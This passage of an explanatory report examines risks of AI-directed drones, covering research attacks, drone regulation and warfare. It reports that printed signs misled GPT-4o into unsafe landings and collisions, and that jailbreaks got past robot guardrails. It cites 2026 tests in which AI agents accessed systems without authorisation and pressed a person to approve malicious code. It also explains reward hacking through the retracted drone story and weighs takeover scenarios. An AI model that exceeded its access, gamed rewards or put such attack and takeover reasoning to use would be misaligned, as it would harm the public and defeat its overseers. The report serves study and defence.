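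More recent work by some of the same researchers offers more argument than new evidence. In *AI robots can go rogue*, an article on the Oxford Martin School's website, Barez (2026) reports that robots refused blunt orders to do harm but accepted them as part of a fictional story. He gives no success rates, and his example of a robot dog and an explosive device closely resembles the 2024 tests. Barez also co-wrote *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026). GRASP Lab's summary of that paper, *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), credits its own explosive-device example to earlier research.

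Barez argues that a robot's safety depends on its surroundings in a way that a chatbot's does not. A robot tilts a kettle with the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. He therefore wants limits that hold even when the AI is wrong, such as zones that a robot's arm cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. For a drone, the nearest equivalents are a geofence that the model does not control and a safety pilot who can override the model.

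### Someone shows the drone a misleading sign

An outsider who cannot send text to a drone may be able to place text in front of its camera. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs meant to mislead models that interpret both images and language. They assumed an attacker who has no access to the drone or its network, but who knows the drone's task and instructions and can practise on the same model. A search program varied the wording and appearance of the signs and kept the versions that misled the model in the most images.

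In the landing task, a model had to choose the safer of two rooftops. In the tracking task, it had to pick out a particular police car, and the attacker wanted it to choose another vehicle. The table gives results for images the researchers had not used to design the signs. InternVL2.5 is a small model with freely available weights.

| Drone task | Model | Attacker's choice without a sign | Attacker's choice with a sign |
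|---|---|---:|---:|
| Emergency landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 71.4% |
| Emergency landing | InternVL2.5 | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking a car | GPT-4o | 0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking a car | InternVL2.5 | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The researchers also ran the landing task in a flight simulator. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to a roof covered in debris in 92 per cent of runs when there was one. The paper's introduction gives a best tracking result of 95.5 per cent on the images used to design the signs, but no result in its main table is above 92.5 per cent.

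The only physical robot in these tests was a small ground vehicle; no real drone flew. Another vehicle blocked its way, but printed signs led GPT-4o to order it forward in 87.8 or 92.5 per cent of tests, depending on where the sign was. In one answer, GPT-4o identified the risk of a collision but still gave the order because of the sign. It had already detected the obstacle, so better image recognition alone would not have solved the problem.

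A sign like this can spoil one decision, such as where to land, but does not give the attacker continuing control of the aircraft. It also works only if the drone's model processes images from the camera. The models in the DroneServer trials did not, so a sign on a roof would have had no effect on them, although text planted in a map listing might have. The results may not hold for models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering out text in images, training models to ignore it, or developing defences with mathematical guarantees, but they leave this to future work.

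Others have tested guardrails, separate programs that check a robot's inputs, plans or actions. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated household robot 300 dangerous instructions, disguised by five jailbreak methods. With GPT-4o as the planner and no guardrail, the robot caused the intended harm in an average of 47.7 per cent of trials. The rate fell to 19.6 per cent when EMBGuard, a model trained for safety checks, was given the robot's plan as text, but only to 31.2 per cent when it was also given the camera image.

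That last result suggests that showing a guardrail the picture may not help it catch misleading signs, although the attacks in this benchmark used text rather than signs. RoboPAIR caused harm in 49.7 per cent of the unguarded trials, far below the 100 per cent it scored in 2024. The figures are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues used different robots and tasks and counted only harm that occurred in the simulator. According to the review *SoK* (2026), many evaluations of defences still measure whether a model refuses a request rather than what the robot then does.

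Wang and colleagues found that guardrails based on simple rules added almost no delay, while those that used an LLM were the slowest. Guardrails that checked individual actions intervened only after the robot had carried out part of its plan, which on a drone could mean after take-off.

### One flaw exposes a whole fleet

A flaw in software shared by a fleet can expose every connected drone, even to an attacker who is not near any of them, whereas a misleading sign affects only the drones that fly past it. A 2026 case shows how this can happen, although it involved robot vacuum cleaners made by DJI, a company best known for drones.

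According to TechCentral.ie (2026), the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a video game controller. He used an AI coding tool to help work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. He then discovered that his own login gave him control of almost 7,000 other people's vacuum cleaners in 24 countries, including their cameras and microphones. He had this access without stealing a password because the server had failed to restrict his login to his own machine.

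TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported that DJI had not yet fully fixed the problem. By March, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026), DJI said it had fully fixed the problem and had promised Azdoufal $30,000. The case shows that an established manufacturer can make a basic error in deciding who may control its machines, and that someone with an AI coding tool can find the error by accident. It is not evidence that DJI's drones had the same flaw.

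A shared flaw is worse than separate ones, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that each of 7,000 drones has its own 1 per cent chance of falling under an attacker's control in a given year. The fleet would lose about 70 drones a year, spread over many days and places. Suppose instead that the drones share one server, with a 1 per cent chance each year of a flaw that exposes all of them. The long-run average is still 70 a year, but an attacker can reach all 7,000 at once in about one year out of 100, and none in the others. Police and air traffic controllers could probably cope with 70 separate incidents a year, but they might not cope with thousands in one afternoon.

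An attacker who compromised an update system could do more lasting damage by replacing the drones' own software, including the code for geofences and failsafes. One advantage of shared systems is that a company can repair its server for every customer at once, whereas a flaw in each aircraft's software may remain until the owner installs an update.

Some drones on a compromised system could not take off, because many consumer drones are stored switched off most of the time. Drones in docks are more exposed because they are kept charged and ready to launch.

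An attack of this kind does not need anyone to agree to a request, so protection depends on passwords, permission checks and people noticing unusual flights. Fortune (2026) discussed the vacuum cleaner case as a warning about what an AI agent could do with similar access. It also reported that 67 per cent of organisations that had suffered cloud attacks cited stolen login details. An intruder using a stolen login would appear in the records as the legitimate operator, at least until someone checked where the commands had come from.

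### Unauthorised access by AI agents so far

During tests in 2026, agents using models from several leading AI companies accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, one agent also invented online identities and pressed a real person to approve malicious code, but the person rejected it. None of the incidents described by Scientific American or Axios involved a drone, and the organisers had authorised all the LLM-directed flights by Ramos Silva and Burke and by Anthropic and Andon Labs.

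Experts disagree about how much to conclude from these incidents. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that testers had asked agents to hack in flawed or permissive settings, and the agents had done so. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several companies had repeatedly chosen unauthorised methods when these seemed useful. Some had done so even though they could have completed the task as intended.

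Hobbhahn's point applies to drones better than Mitchell's reassurance, because an operator may also give an agent a broad goal and careless permissions. But the agents in these tests were working on computing problems, which a drone would not have helped them solve. An agent with a physical task, such as photographing a building, would have more reason to use one.

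## What could a drone do or transmit for an AI system, and how great is the danger?

A drone lets an AI system see a place, carry something there, block the way or cause damage. It can also convey information through pictures, a relayed radio signal, a memory card or a spoken message. A typical small drone can do these things for less than half an hour, within about ten kilometres of its take-off point. An AI agent could often get the same result more easily by paying or persuading a person. Drones become much more dangerous when many act at once, or when they do jobs that people would refuse.

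### Looking, carrying, blocking and crashing

Most civilian drones already have a camera, so observation needs no change to the aircraft. An agent could use one to inspect a roof, count lorries in a yard or find a lost walker, but also to follow someone home. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, points out that being followed by a drone might be intimidating even if the drone is unarmed.

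Delivery is harder, because a person normally loads the parcel and another person picks it up. An ordinary quadcopter could bring a spare part to the roof of a locked building, but it has no hands, so it could not open the door, find the broken machine or fit the part.

Obstructing other aircraft takes the least skill. An airport may stop flights if someone sees a drone near the runway, and a firefighting helicopter may have to stay away from a fire if a drone is flying nearby. An AI agent could easily cause this by accident, since a drone will hover in place until a slow model produces its next command.

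The damage from a crash depends mostly on the drone's weight and speed. A moving object's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

At 15 metres a second, a 250-gram drone has about 28 joules of kinetic energy and a 25-kilogram one about 2,800. The larger drone would gain roughly another 24,500 joules by falling 100 metres, if air resistance were negligible. Vermeer and colleagues count large drones as dangerous even without a weapon, because they could crash into a crowd or a vulnerable site. Explosives make small drones dangerous too, as the war in Ukraine has shown.

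### How far a drone can go and how much it can carry

Assume that a small drone can fly for 30 minutes, that its autopilot keeps a fifth of the battery in reserve, and that it cruises at 15 metres a second in still air. It then has 24 usable minutes:

$$15\ \text{m/s} \times 24\ \text{min} \times 60\ \text{s/min} = 21{,}600\ \text{m} = 21.6\ \text{km}$$

If the drone has to return, it can go only 10.8 km away. Ten minutes of filming at the far end would reduce this to 6.3 km, assuming that hovering uses as much power as cruising. Without filming, a wind of 5 metres a second along the route would reduce the distance to 9.6 km, because the drone would travel at 10 metres a second in one direction and 20 in the other.

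Over the same 24 minutes, a radio link at 10 megabits a second would send about 1.8 gigabytes, enough for a compressed video of the flight. A 512-gigabyte memory card would hold more than 280 times as much, so a survey team without mobile coverage might sensibly send its footage back to base by drone. Someone or something would have to put the card in the drone and read it at the other end.

An AI system in a data centre rarely has this problem. Its ordinary internet connection, at one gigabit a second, could send the contents of the card in about 68 minutes, and nobody would need to be there. Carrying data by drone would make sense mainly where there is no network, or where someone has cut the connection or is monitoring it. Researchers have also studied hidden data channels, which carry information out of a computer by means its designers never intended for communication.

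A drone can also extend a radio link, because height gives it a clear line of sight. Over flat ground, the distance to the horizon depends on the Earth's radius, *R*, and the height of the antenna, *h*:

$$d \approx \sqrt{2Rh}$$

An antenna two metres above the ground has a horizon about 5 km away, and raising it to 100 metres extends that to about 36 km. A drone could therefore connect a valley to the outside world after a storm, but another drone would have to replace it when its battery ran down.

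An AI system could use a drone's loudspeaker to tell a stranded walker that help was on its way. It could also direct a crowd towards a particular exit, and some people might obey if the drone looked official. In most other situations, it can speak to people by telephone.

### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb is the best-known case of people using short-range drones deep inside another country. On 1 June 2025, the roofs of wooden cabins on lorries near several Russian air bases opened by remote control, and small armed drones flew out to attack bombers parked at the bases. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine, according to *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, estimates that drones of this type can fly little more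 than ten kilometres, so the lorries had to bring them within five to ten kilometres of their targets.

Ukraine said it launched 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. The defence intelligence company Janes matched video of the attack with satellite images, and its *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) counts 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. The attack on a fifth base failed because munitions exploded on the way there.

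CSIS and Janes both identify the software as ArduPilot, one of the two autopilots in the DroneServer trials. It had a limited role, keeping each drone steady while a pilot, possibly in Ukraine, steered it using Russia's mobile phone networks. Footage of the control screen shows that the software could also fly the drones to preset points, but Janes thinks pilots probably took over near the targets.

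Ukraine's Security Service describes a larger role for AI. According to its statement *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*, some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route. But an ordinary autopilot can follow a stored route without a signal, so this may have been only a simple failsafe.

CSIS reports that the planners studied Soviet aircraft in Ukrainian museums and probably used them to train image-recognition software. It lists AI-enabled targeting among the operation's lessons, but this goes further than its evidence, since it acknowledges that nobody has publicly confirmed any autonomous strikes. Federico Borsari of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) found no direct evidence that AI guided the final approach. He attributes the operation's success to planning, creativity and deception.

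Operation Spiderweb took a great deal of human work. In his address on the evening of the attack, *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory* (2025), President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that the 117 drones had "a corresponding number of drone operators". According to Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025), the head of the Security Service, Vasyl Maliuk, later said that each pilot had a particular aircraft to hit and a model of the surrounding terrain. The pilots had trained for months, according to Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

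Before that, Ukrainian agents had spent a year and a half getting the drones into position. They set up a haulage company in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, bought five lorries and hired drivers to carry ordinary cargo as a cover, according to the Security Service's *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis*. A married couple living in the city put together 150 drones and eight cabins. The service also had to bribe Russian customs officers.

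The plan went wrong several times. According to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, Maliuk said the drivers' drinking over the spring holidays had delayed the operation by a month. Another time, a cabin roof shifted and the driver found the drones inside. Forces News reports that he called his employer, who told him the cabins were hunting shelters and the drones were for monitoring wildlife. He believed this and got a local tractor driver to help him mend the roof. Separately, a fire and explosion destroyed a cabin and killed its driver.

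An LLM could probably have invented the story about wildlife, written to the drivers and planned their routes. It could not have assembled drones in a warehouse or mended a roof, so the operation is weak evidence that an AI system could do something similar without human help. It is stronger evidence that human helpers need not understand what they are helping with. Maliuk said that neither the people who built the drones nor those who drove them to the bases knew about the attack.

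Software is replacing the pilots faster than any other part of the operation. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, June 2025) described Russia and Ukraine as still racing to develop drones that depended less on people. A year later, RBC-Ukraine reported that some Ukrainian drones were using a neural network to recognise military equipment and steer the final dive. A Latvian officer has suggested that something similar may explain why two stray Ukrainian drones hit the same spot at an oil depot in Latvia in May 2026, according to European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones* (2026). If he is right, the software guided the drones accurately, but to a target in the wrong country. In either case, the AI is narrow and pursues an aim that a person gave it.

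### The drone that did not kill its operator

The most famous story about a drone turning against its operators is false. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its human supervisor because the supervisor sometimes forbade strikes. When the trainers deducted points for the killing, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the supervisor's orders. DroneDJ's *When bloodthirsty AI drone 'killed' its human operator during tests* repeated the story at length and added the Air Force's denial near the end.

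No such simulation took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* reports that Hamilton told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which organised the conference, that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The War Zone added the same correction to its report. Even in the original version, nobody was killed, because the supervisor was simulated.

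The thought experiment still describes a real difficulty in training AI, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a drone gets one point for each missile site it destroys. It finds ten sites, and its supervisor forbids strikes on four of them. The drone scores six if it obeys and ten if it kills the supervisor and destroys every site. A five-point penalty for killing the supervisor cuts the second score to five, so obeying now scores higher. But the drone can still score ten by destroying the tower that relays the supervisor's orders, because this stops the orders without incurring the penalty.

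The designers could remove this incentive by giving points only for strikes that the supervisor had approved. The software could learn to attack the supervisor and the tower only if someone had built a simulation that allowed those attacks and stopped the orders when they happened. This makes the story less likely as an accident of training than it sounds.

### RAND's argument

Vermeer and colleagues discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. They do not predict when it will arrive and note that experts disagree. They start with the number of machines AGI might be able to use. The world already has millions of robots, including drones and self-driving cars, and the total expected this decade far exceeds the number of people who work for the US government, including the armed forces.

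Attackers can hack robots because robots contain computers. AGI might make this easier and let one attacker direct a great many robots, each of which could work out for itself how to carry out an order. The paper compares a hacked robot to a disloyal employee, because it is already inside the home or warehouse and the people there are used to it. If many robots had the same flaw, an attacker might be able to take control of them all with a single software update. The damage would depend on what the robots could do, and an attacker could exploit the same features that make them useful to their owners.

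The paper sorts the possible results by who is responsible and how bad they are:

| Who uses the robots | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, staff and their families | Continuing campaign of violence | Insurgency | General warfare |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opposing groups | Series of assaults | Terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
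| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

In the paper's most severe scenario, a state or an AGI acting against human wishes uses drones and ground robots to attack fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while driverless vehicles block the roads. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container shipping. Vermeer and colleagues conclude that governments should act before such robots are common, because designs and standards are cheaper to change then. They favor restricting certain combinations of abilities in sensitive settings over a general ban.

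However, they expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and believe existing security practices could reduce those risks if companies applied them properly. Their warning is mainly about robots that can move around, handle objects skilfully and run an AGI on board, and a camera drone can do only the first of these.

The argument about shared flaws is persuasive, and the DJI vacuum cleaner case illustrated it on a small scale. The comparison between the numbers of robots and government staff is less helpful, because cars also outnumber police officers and the danger depends on how many machines one attacker can control at once. The table ranks threats by severity but gives no probabilities, so a government can't use it to decide which ones to prepare for first. The text mentions an AI acting for its own ends, but the table has no row for it.

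The port example also depends on explosives. A hijacked delivery drone would normally be carrying a customer's package, so a person or a much more dexterous robot would have to load the explosives. Spiderweb's drones were armed from the start, but people had to smuggle them into the country. An attacker who took over drones that were already in the right place would avoid most of that work, but would be using aircraft that weren't built as weapons.

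### Drones in arguments about AI takeover

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast, describes an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. Drones appear only near the end, in a passage quoted in *My response to AI 2027* (vitalik.eth, 2025). An AI covers the land with factories and solar panels, decides that people are in the way, and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Drones then hunt down the few survivors. The AI has already won by then, so drones are not the reason it wins.

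The response is by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He thinks the biological attack is far from certain to succeed. He objects that the scenario gives powerful AI to only one side, and asks what would happen if the people under attack had it too. The same objection applies to drones, since defenders could use AI to find and stop them.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson give robots and drones a more central role, arguing that a machine acting in the physical world can do irreversible harm, whereas a software company can often restore a backup. Robots that could build and repair other robots would remove one of the main reasons for an AI to need people. Shutting down a misbehaving fleet might require visiting every warehouse, hospital and home that has one of its machines. Keeping every robot connected would let its maker switch it off remotely, but an attacker could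 use the connection too. They describe these ideas as their current intuitions and are starting a laboratory to work on the problem.

They also argue that robots could make a coup easier, because a coup normally needs thousands of soldiers to go along with it. If machines did the soldiers' work, a few leaders might be enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar argument. He has written about "a swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones" (quoted in UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*). Business Today (2026) reports his warning that one leader could in theory control an army of 10 million autonomous drones, with no soldiers to question an unlawful order.

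A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that everyone who knows about a planned attack has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

$$P = 1 - 0.99^n$$

With 117 people, the chance is about 69 per cent, and with five it is about 5 per cent. The figures are only illustrative, because real conspirators influence one another, but they show how much secrecy a leader could gain by replacing pilots with software. In this argument, drones provide secrecy that hired people could not, and the AI doesn't need any aims of its own to be dangerous, because it only has to follow a bad leader's orders.

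### Range, charging and repair

A range of 10.8 km does much more to protect a distant town from one drone than to protect a country from a takeover through a network of docks. A drone that has to return to its dock can reach any point within that distance, an area of about 366 square kilometres. Allowing for overlap, about 800 well-placed docks would cover the United Kingdom. A company could build that many, although it would need permission, land and electricity for each one, and an attacker would then have to gain control of the network.

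Cost is not much of an obstacle for a government either. CSIS puts the price of the Spiderweb drones at $600 to $1,000 each. At the higher price, all 117 would have cost $117,000, excluding the lorries, the cabins and a year and a half of work. Ten million drones at that price would cost $10 billion. That is far more than an AI agent could spend with a user's credit card, but many states could afford it.

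The war also shows what large numbers of drones can achieve. By June 2026, Ukrainian drones had knocked out refineries and left Russia struggling to supply fuel to its cities, according to Axios' *Ukraine's drones take the war to Russia* (2026). Zelenskyy said Russia had sent nearly 500 drones against Ukraine the night before Spiderweb. But both countries have factories, mechanics and soldiers to support their thousands of drones, and an AI system acting alone would not have that support.

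Automated docks can recharge drones but not repair them. The Spiderweb cabins were crude docks, with batteries and solar panels that kept the drones charged for long periods, but one cabin needed a new roof fitting and another caught fire. Commercial docks, such as those that work with FlytBase's software, are presumably much more reliable, but propellers still chip and batteries wear out.

Suppose that an AI system controls a fleet of 1,000 docked drones and nobody helps it. Each drone makes ten flights a day, and one flight in 200 ends with a fault that only a person could fix. The number still working after *t* days is:

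$$N(t) = 1000 \times 0.995^{10t}$$

Half the fleet would be out of action after two weeks, and only about 220 drones would be left after a month. With one fault in 2,000 flights, the fleet would take about twenty weeks to shrink by half. These failure rates are invented, but any fleet that nobody repairs would shrink in a similar way. A lack of mechanics would do little to stop an attack lasting one afternoon, but it would be a serious obstacle to holding power for years, unless robots could do the repairs and make the spare parts.

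Such robots do not exist yet in useful numbers. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one participant estimates it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human-like abilities to 100 million or more affordable, easily repaired robots. The other replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but agrees that they are not very useful. A very capable AI might shorten the process by designing better robots and factories, but it would still need people for the early stages, and those people would have time to notice what they were building.

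### Would an AI system do better with people?

Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI systems could defeat humanity without bodies. He asks readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. We would have reason to worry about them even though they could not touch anything. Similarly, a large number of AI systems could earn money, break into computers and persuade people to act for them.

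If he is right, a ban on drones would do little to prevent a takeover. Al-Sibai reports a related point about work in *Anthropic Researchers Warn That Humans Could End Up Being "Meat Robots"*. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, suggested that people might end up carrying out an AI's physical tasks as "meat robots".

For most jobs that an AI agent might want done today, a person is a better choice than a drone. People can open doors, climb stairs, carry a heavy box and travel across a country by train. They can also deal with surprises, like the lorry driver who found someone with a tractor. An agent that wanted a photograph of a building would usually do better to hire a local photographer, if it could find a willing one, than to obtain a drone. The case of the Spiderweb drivers shows that a plausible cover story can be enough to get people to help with something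 they might otherwise refuse.

A docked drone is more useful than a person to an agent that needs secrecy or needs something done within minutes at night. Drones are available at any hour, whereas people can back out, remember who hired them and go to the police. A drone may still leave flight records. Its advantage is greatest when the job is openly violent and requires many participants, because a cover story will not satisfy someone told to fire on a crowd.

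The most serious danger from AI-controlled drones therefore comes from people who already have armed forces or a large fleet and could use AI to act without the consent of pilots and soldiers. An AI agent that misuses an ordinary drone could invade someone's privacy, close a runway or injure a bystander. These risks are enough to justify regulating its flights. The agent would need to control the factories, docks and repair shops that keep drones flying before it could use them to take over a country.

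## What do United States rules require when software does the flying?

US law already allows software to fly a small civilian drone, as long as a certified person can step in. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national aviation regulator, set this condition in Part 107, which has governed most commercial drone flights since 2016. In August 2025 it proposed a separate rule, Part 108, for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Software would do all the steering under Part 108, and nobody would need a pilot's certificate. Both rules impose duties on people and companies, so they affect an AI agent only through whoever runs it.

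### The person who must be able to step in

Part 107 applies to drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg). At first it allowed only daytime flights within the pilot's sight, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). The FAA relaxed it in 2021 to permit some flights at night and over people. Hobbyists and public bodies can fly under other rules, but a farmer checking crops for her business would normally come under Part 107.

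| Part 107 requirement | What it involves | Does it depend on a human who can intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The owner registers each drone and marks it with its number | No |
| Certified remote pilot | One person, who has passed a written test, commands each flight | Yes |
| Visual line of sight | The pilot must be able to see the drone without binoculars or a camera | Yes |
| Height and speed | Usually no more than 400 feet (122 metres) above the ground, and no faster than 100 mph | No, since software can enforce both |
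| One drone at a time | Nobody may act as remote pilot for two drones at once | Yes |
| Airspace authorisation | The pilot needs permission to fly in controlled airspace, mostly near airports | Only to follow any instructions that come with it |
| Waivers | The FAA can lift several of these limits if the applicant shows that the flight would be safe | Usually, through the conditions attached |

These rules still allow automated flight. FAA guidance lets a pilot load a route and leave the autopilot to follow it, as long as the pilot can change the route or height, or order the drone to land immediately. The pilot can give those orders through software, without a joystick. A farmer watching a drone that an LLM commands through DroneServer could therefore meet the condition with a laptop and a reliable "land" button. The button should send its command straight to the autopilot, because going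 through the LLM would add delay and the model might misinterpret the command.

Part 107 also bars anyone without a certificate from handling the controls, unless a certified pilot is supervising and can take over at once. Federal aviation rules define a "person" as an individual, a company or a similar body, so the ban does not cover an LLM, which could not earn a certificate either. The law probably treats the model as part of the equipment. The remote pilot remains responsible for the flight, including any part the model directed.

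The one-drone limit likewise restricts the pilot, not the computer, so a single LLM may direct five drones if each drone has its own certified pilot in charge. The limit exists because a person can watch only so much at once, which is still true when an LLM gives the orders.

Pilots also keep the drone in sight so they can avoid crewed aircraft, which always have priority under Part 107. A pilot standing in a field can hear a helicopter before it appears and bring the drone down. The models in the DroneServer trials would not have detected the helicopter.

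Airspace authorisation is already largely automatic. A pilot can use a phone app to request permission to fly near an airport through a system called LAANC, and software often approves the request within seconds if the height is below the limit the FAA has set for that spot. An AI agent could fill in the request as easily as a person. The approval covers a place, a height and a time, but not the purpose of the flight.

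### Waivers

Companies that want one pilot to fly many drones, or want to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, currently ask the FAA for a waiver or an exemption. Drone light shows, for example, rely on waivers of the limit of one drone per pilot, which let a few people supervise hundreds of aircraft. According to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, applicants for out-of-sight flights must show how their drones will detect and avoid other aircraft. Applicants can use satellite positioning, onboard sensors or radar.

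A light show follows a rehearsed programme, so it is easier to justify in an application than a fleet whose next move depends on an LLM. If an applicant's LLM failed as often as those in Ramos Silva and Burke's survey flights, the applicant would have to show that other software would keep the flight safe.

A newer route may suit AI experiments better. On 1 April 2026 the FAA explained how it would use Section 927 of a 2024 law, which lets it waive any of its regulations for certain drone flights. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* notes that applicants do not have to show a public benefit, as they do for an exemption. One of the four grounds for eligibility is that the flight involves new technology or has no precedent, and a single ground can be enough. A fleet directed by an LLM could plausibly qualify. The FAA will still consider whether the flight would harm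 safety, or would be as safe as one that followed the rule.

### The status of Part 108

As of 3 December 2026, Part 108 was not yet law. The final version had been under review at the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs since 10 July. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, Congress required the FAA to issue the final rule within 16 months of publishing the proposal, or by 7 December.

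The FAA has missed earlier deadlines. Congress wanted the proposal by September 2024, and the FAA published it almost eleven months late. A June 2025 presidential order called for a final rule within 240 days, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and that deadline passed in early February 2026. Missing the December deadline would not cancel the rule, but operators would have to keep using waivers in the meantime.

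Some of the security requirements also seem unsettled. In September 2026, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) invited drone companies to discuss them at technical roundtables (DroneLife, 2026). The final rule could differ from the proposal on any of the points that follow.

### Permits, certificates and the aircraft

The FAA published the proposal as *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025). It would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg), including cargo, to fly out of their operators' sight at up to 400 feet, according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025).

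An operator would need either a permit or a certificate. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, permits would be for lower-risk work, with limits on fleet size, weight and type of operation, and the agency expects to issue them quickly. Certificates would be for higher-risk work, such as flights with larger aircraft or fleets, and would bring closer supervision. A permit for aerial surveying, for example, would cover up to 25 active drones of up to 110 pounds (50 kg) each, while one for package delivery would cover up to 100 active drones of up to 55 pounds each.

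These categories would usefully restrict what an AI agent could do with a drone. A survey permit does not cover deliveries, so an agent that used a survey drone to send a spare part to a farm worker would put its operator in breach. Perkins Coie's *FAA Proposes New Rule To Normalize Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* explains that the operator would also need FAA approval for the area in which it planned to fly. A geofence around that area would stop the agent from flying the drone outside it, as long as the agent had no permission to remove the geofence.

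The drone would need what the FAA calls airworthiness acceptance. The manufacturer would test the aircraft against industry-written standards and declare that it met them, which is quicker than the case-by-case certification of an airliner. Whether this process would examine an LLM probably depends on whether the LLM is built into the drone's control system. If it is, the manufacturer's declaration could cover it. If the LLM only sends requests to that system, as a customer might, it would be much easier to treat as outside the declaration, and the operator could then replace it without changing anything the manufacturer had tested.

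### A company in place of a pilot

Part 108 would eliminate the role of remote pilot. The operator, usually a company, would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility for safety and compliance, and flight coordinators to oversee the flights. The operator would have to train these people and make sure they were competent, but they would not need FAA certificates. Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* describes this as a move from certifying individuals to holding organisations accountable. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) adds that the operator would need a principal base of operations, which inspectors could visit.

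The FAA argues that a pilot's certificate no longer fits the job. In a passage quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), it writes that with more autonomy "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease", and that the industry has come to rely on technology more than on human intervention for safety. That reasonably describes a delivery drone following a tested route, but it is much less true of an LLM choosing the route, since the LLMs in Ramos Silva and Burke's trials were less reliable than an ordinary script.

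DLA Piper (2025) explains that flight coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems and would not control the aircraft directly. They could still intervene if something went wrong, according to Commercial UAV News' *How the Drone Industry Is Responding to the BVLOS NPRM*. In Autonomy Global's *Drone Policy Update*, an industry speaker says that drones with manual controls would not be eligible, so many existing operators would have to buy new aircraft.

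This would remove a safeguard that Ramos Silva and Burke relied on in their real flights, a safety pilot with a radio controller. If an LLM sends a drone the wrong way, a coordinator's order to stop or land should be enough, because the autopilot is still working properly. But that order may not be enough when the autopilot itself is wrong, as it was when heat affected their drone's altitude sensor. A pilot standing nearby could see the drone sinking and push the stick up, but a coordinator several kilometres away might not notice the problem because the instruments would show a steady height.

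Some in the drone industry object too. The delivery company DroneUp wants to keep the remote pilot and calls "flight coordinator" an ambiguous title that lacks the rigour of established aviation jobs. Failing that, it would accept a new title and stricter training. DroneXL's *FAA Forgot Drone Pilot in Part 108* (2025) proposes a separate category for low-risk flights beyond the pilot's sight, in which a certified pilot either steers by hand or uses a simple programmed route. An LLM might fit that category if it drew up a route for a pilot to check before take-off, but would not fit easily if it changed its plans in the air.

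### How many drones can one person watch?

The proposal would let one person oversee several drones. According to Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, one supervisor could be responsible for a whole fleet in certain routine operations, though some experts find the proposal's treatment of supervision inconsistent.

A rough calculation shows how supervision gets harder as the fleet grows. Suppose that each drone needs a person's attention for 20 seconds in every ten minutes, at random, so that the chance of its needing attention at any moment is *p* = 1/30. With *n* drones, the chance that at least two need attention at once is:

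$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n - np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

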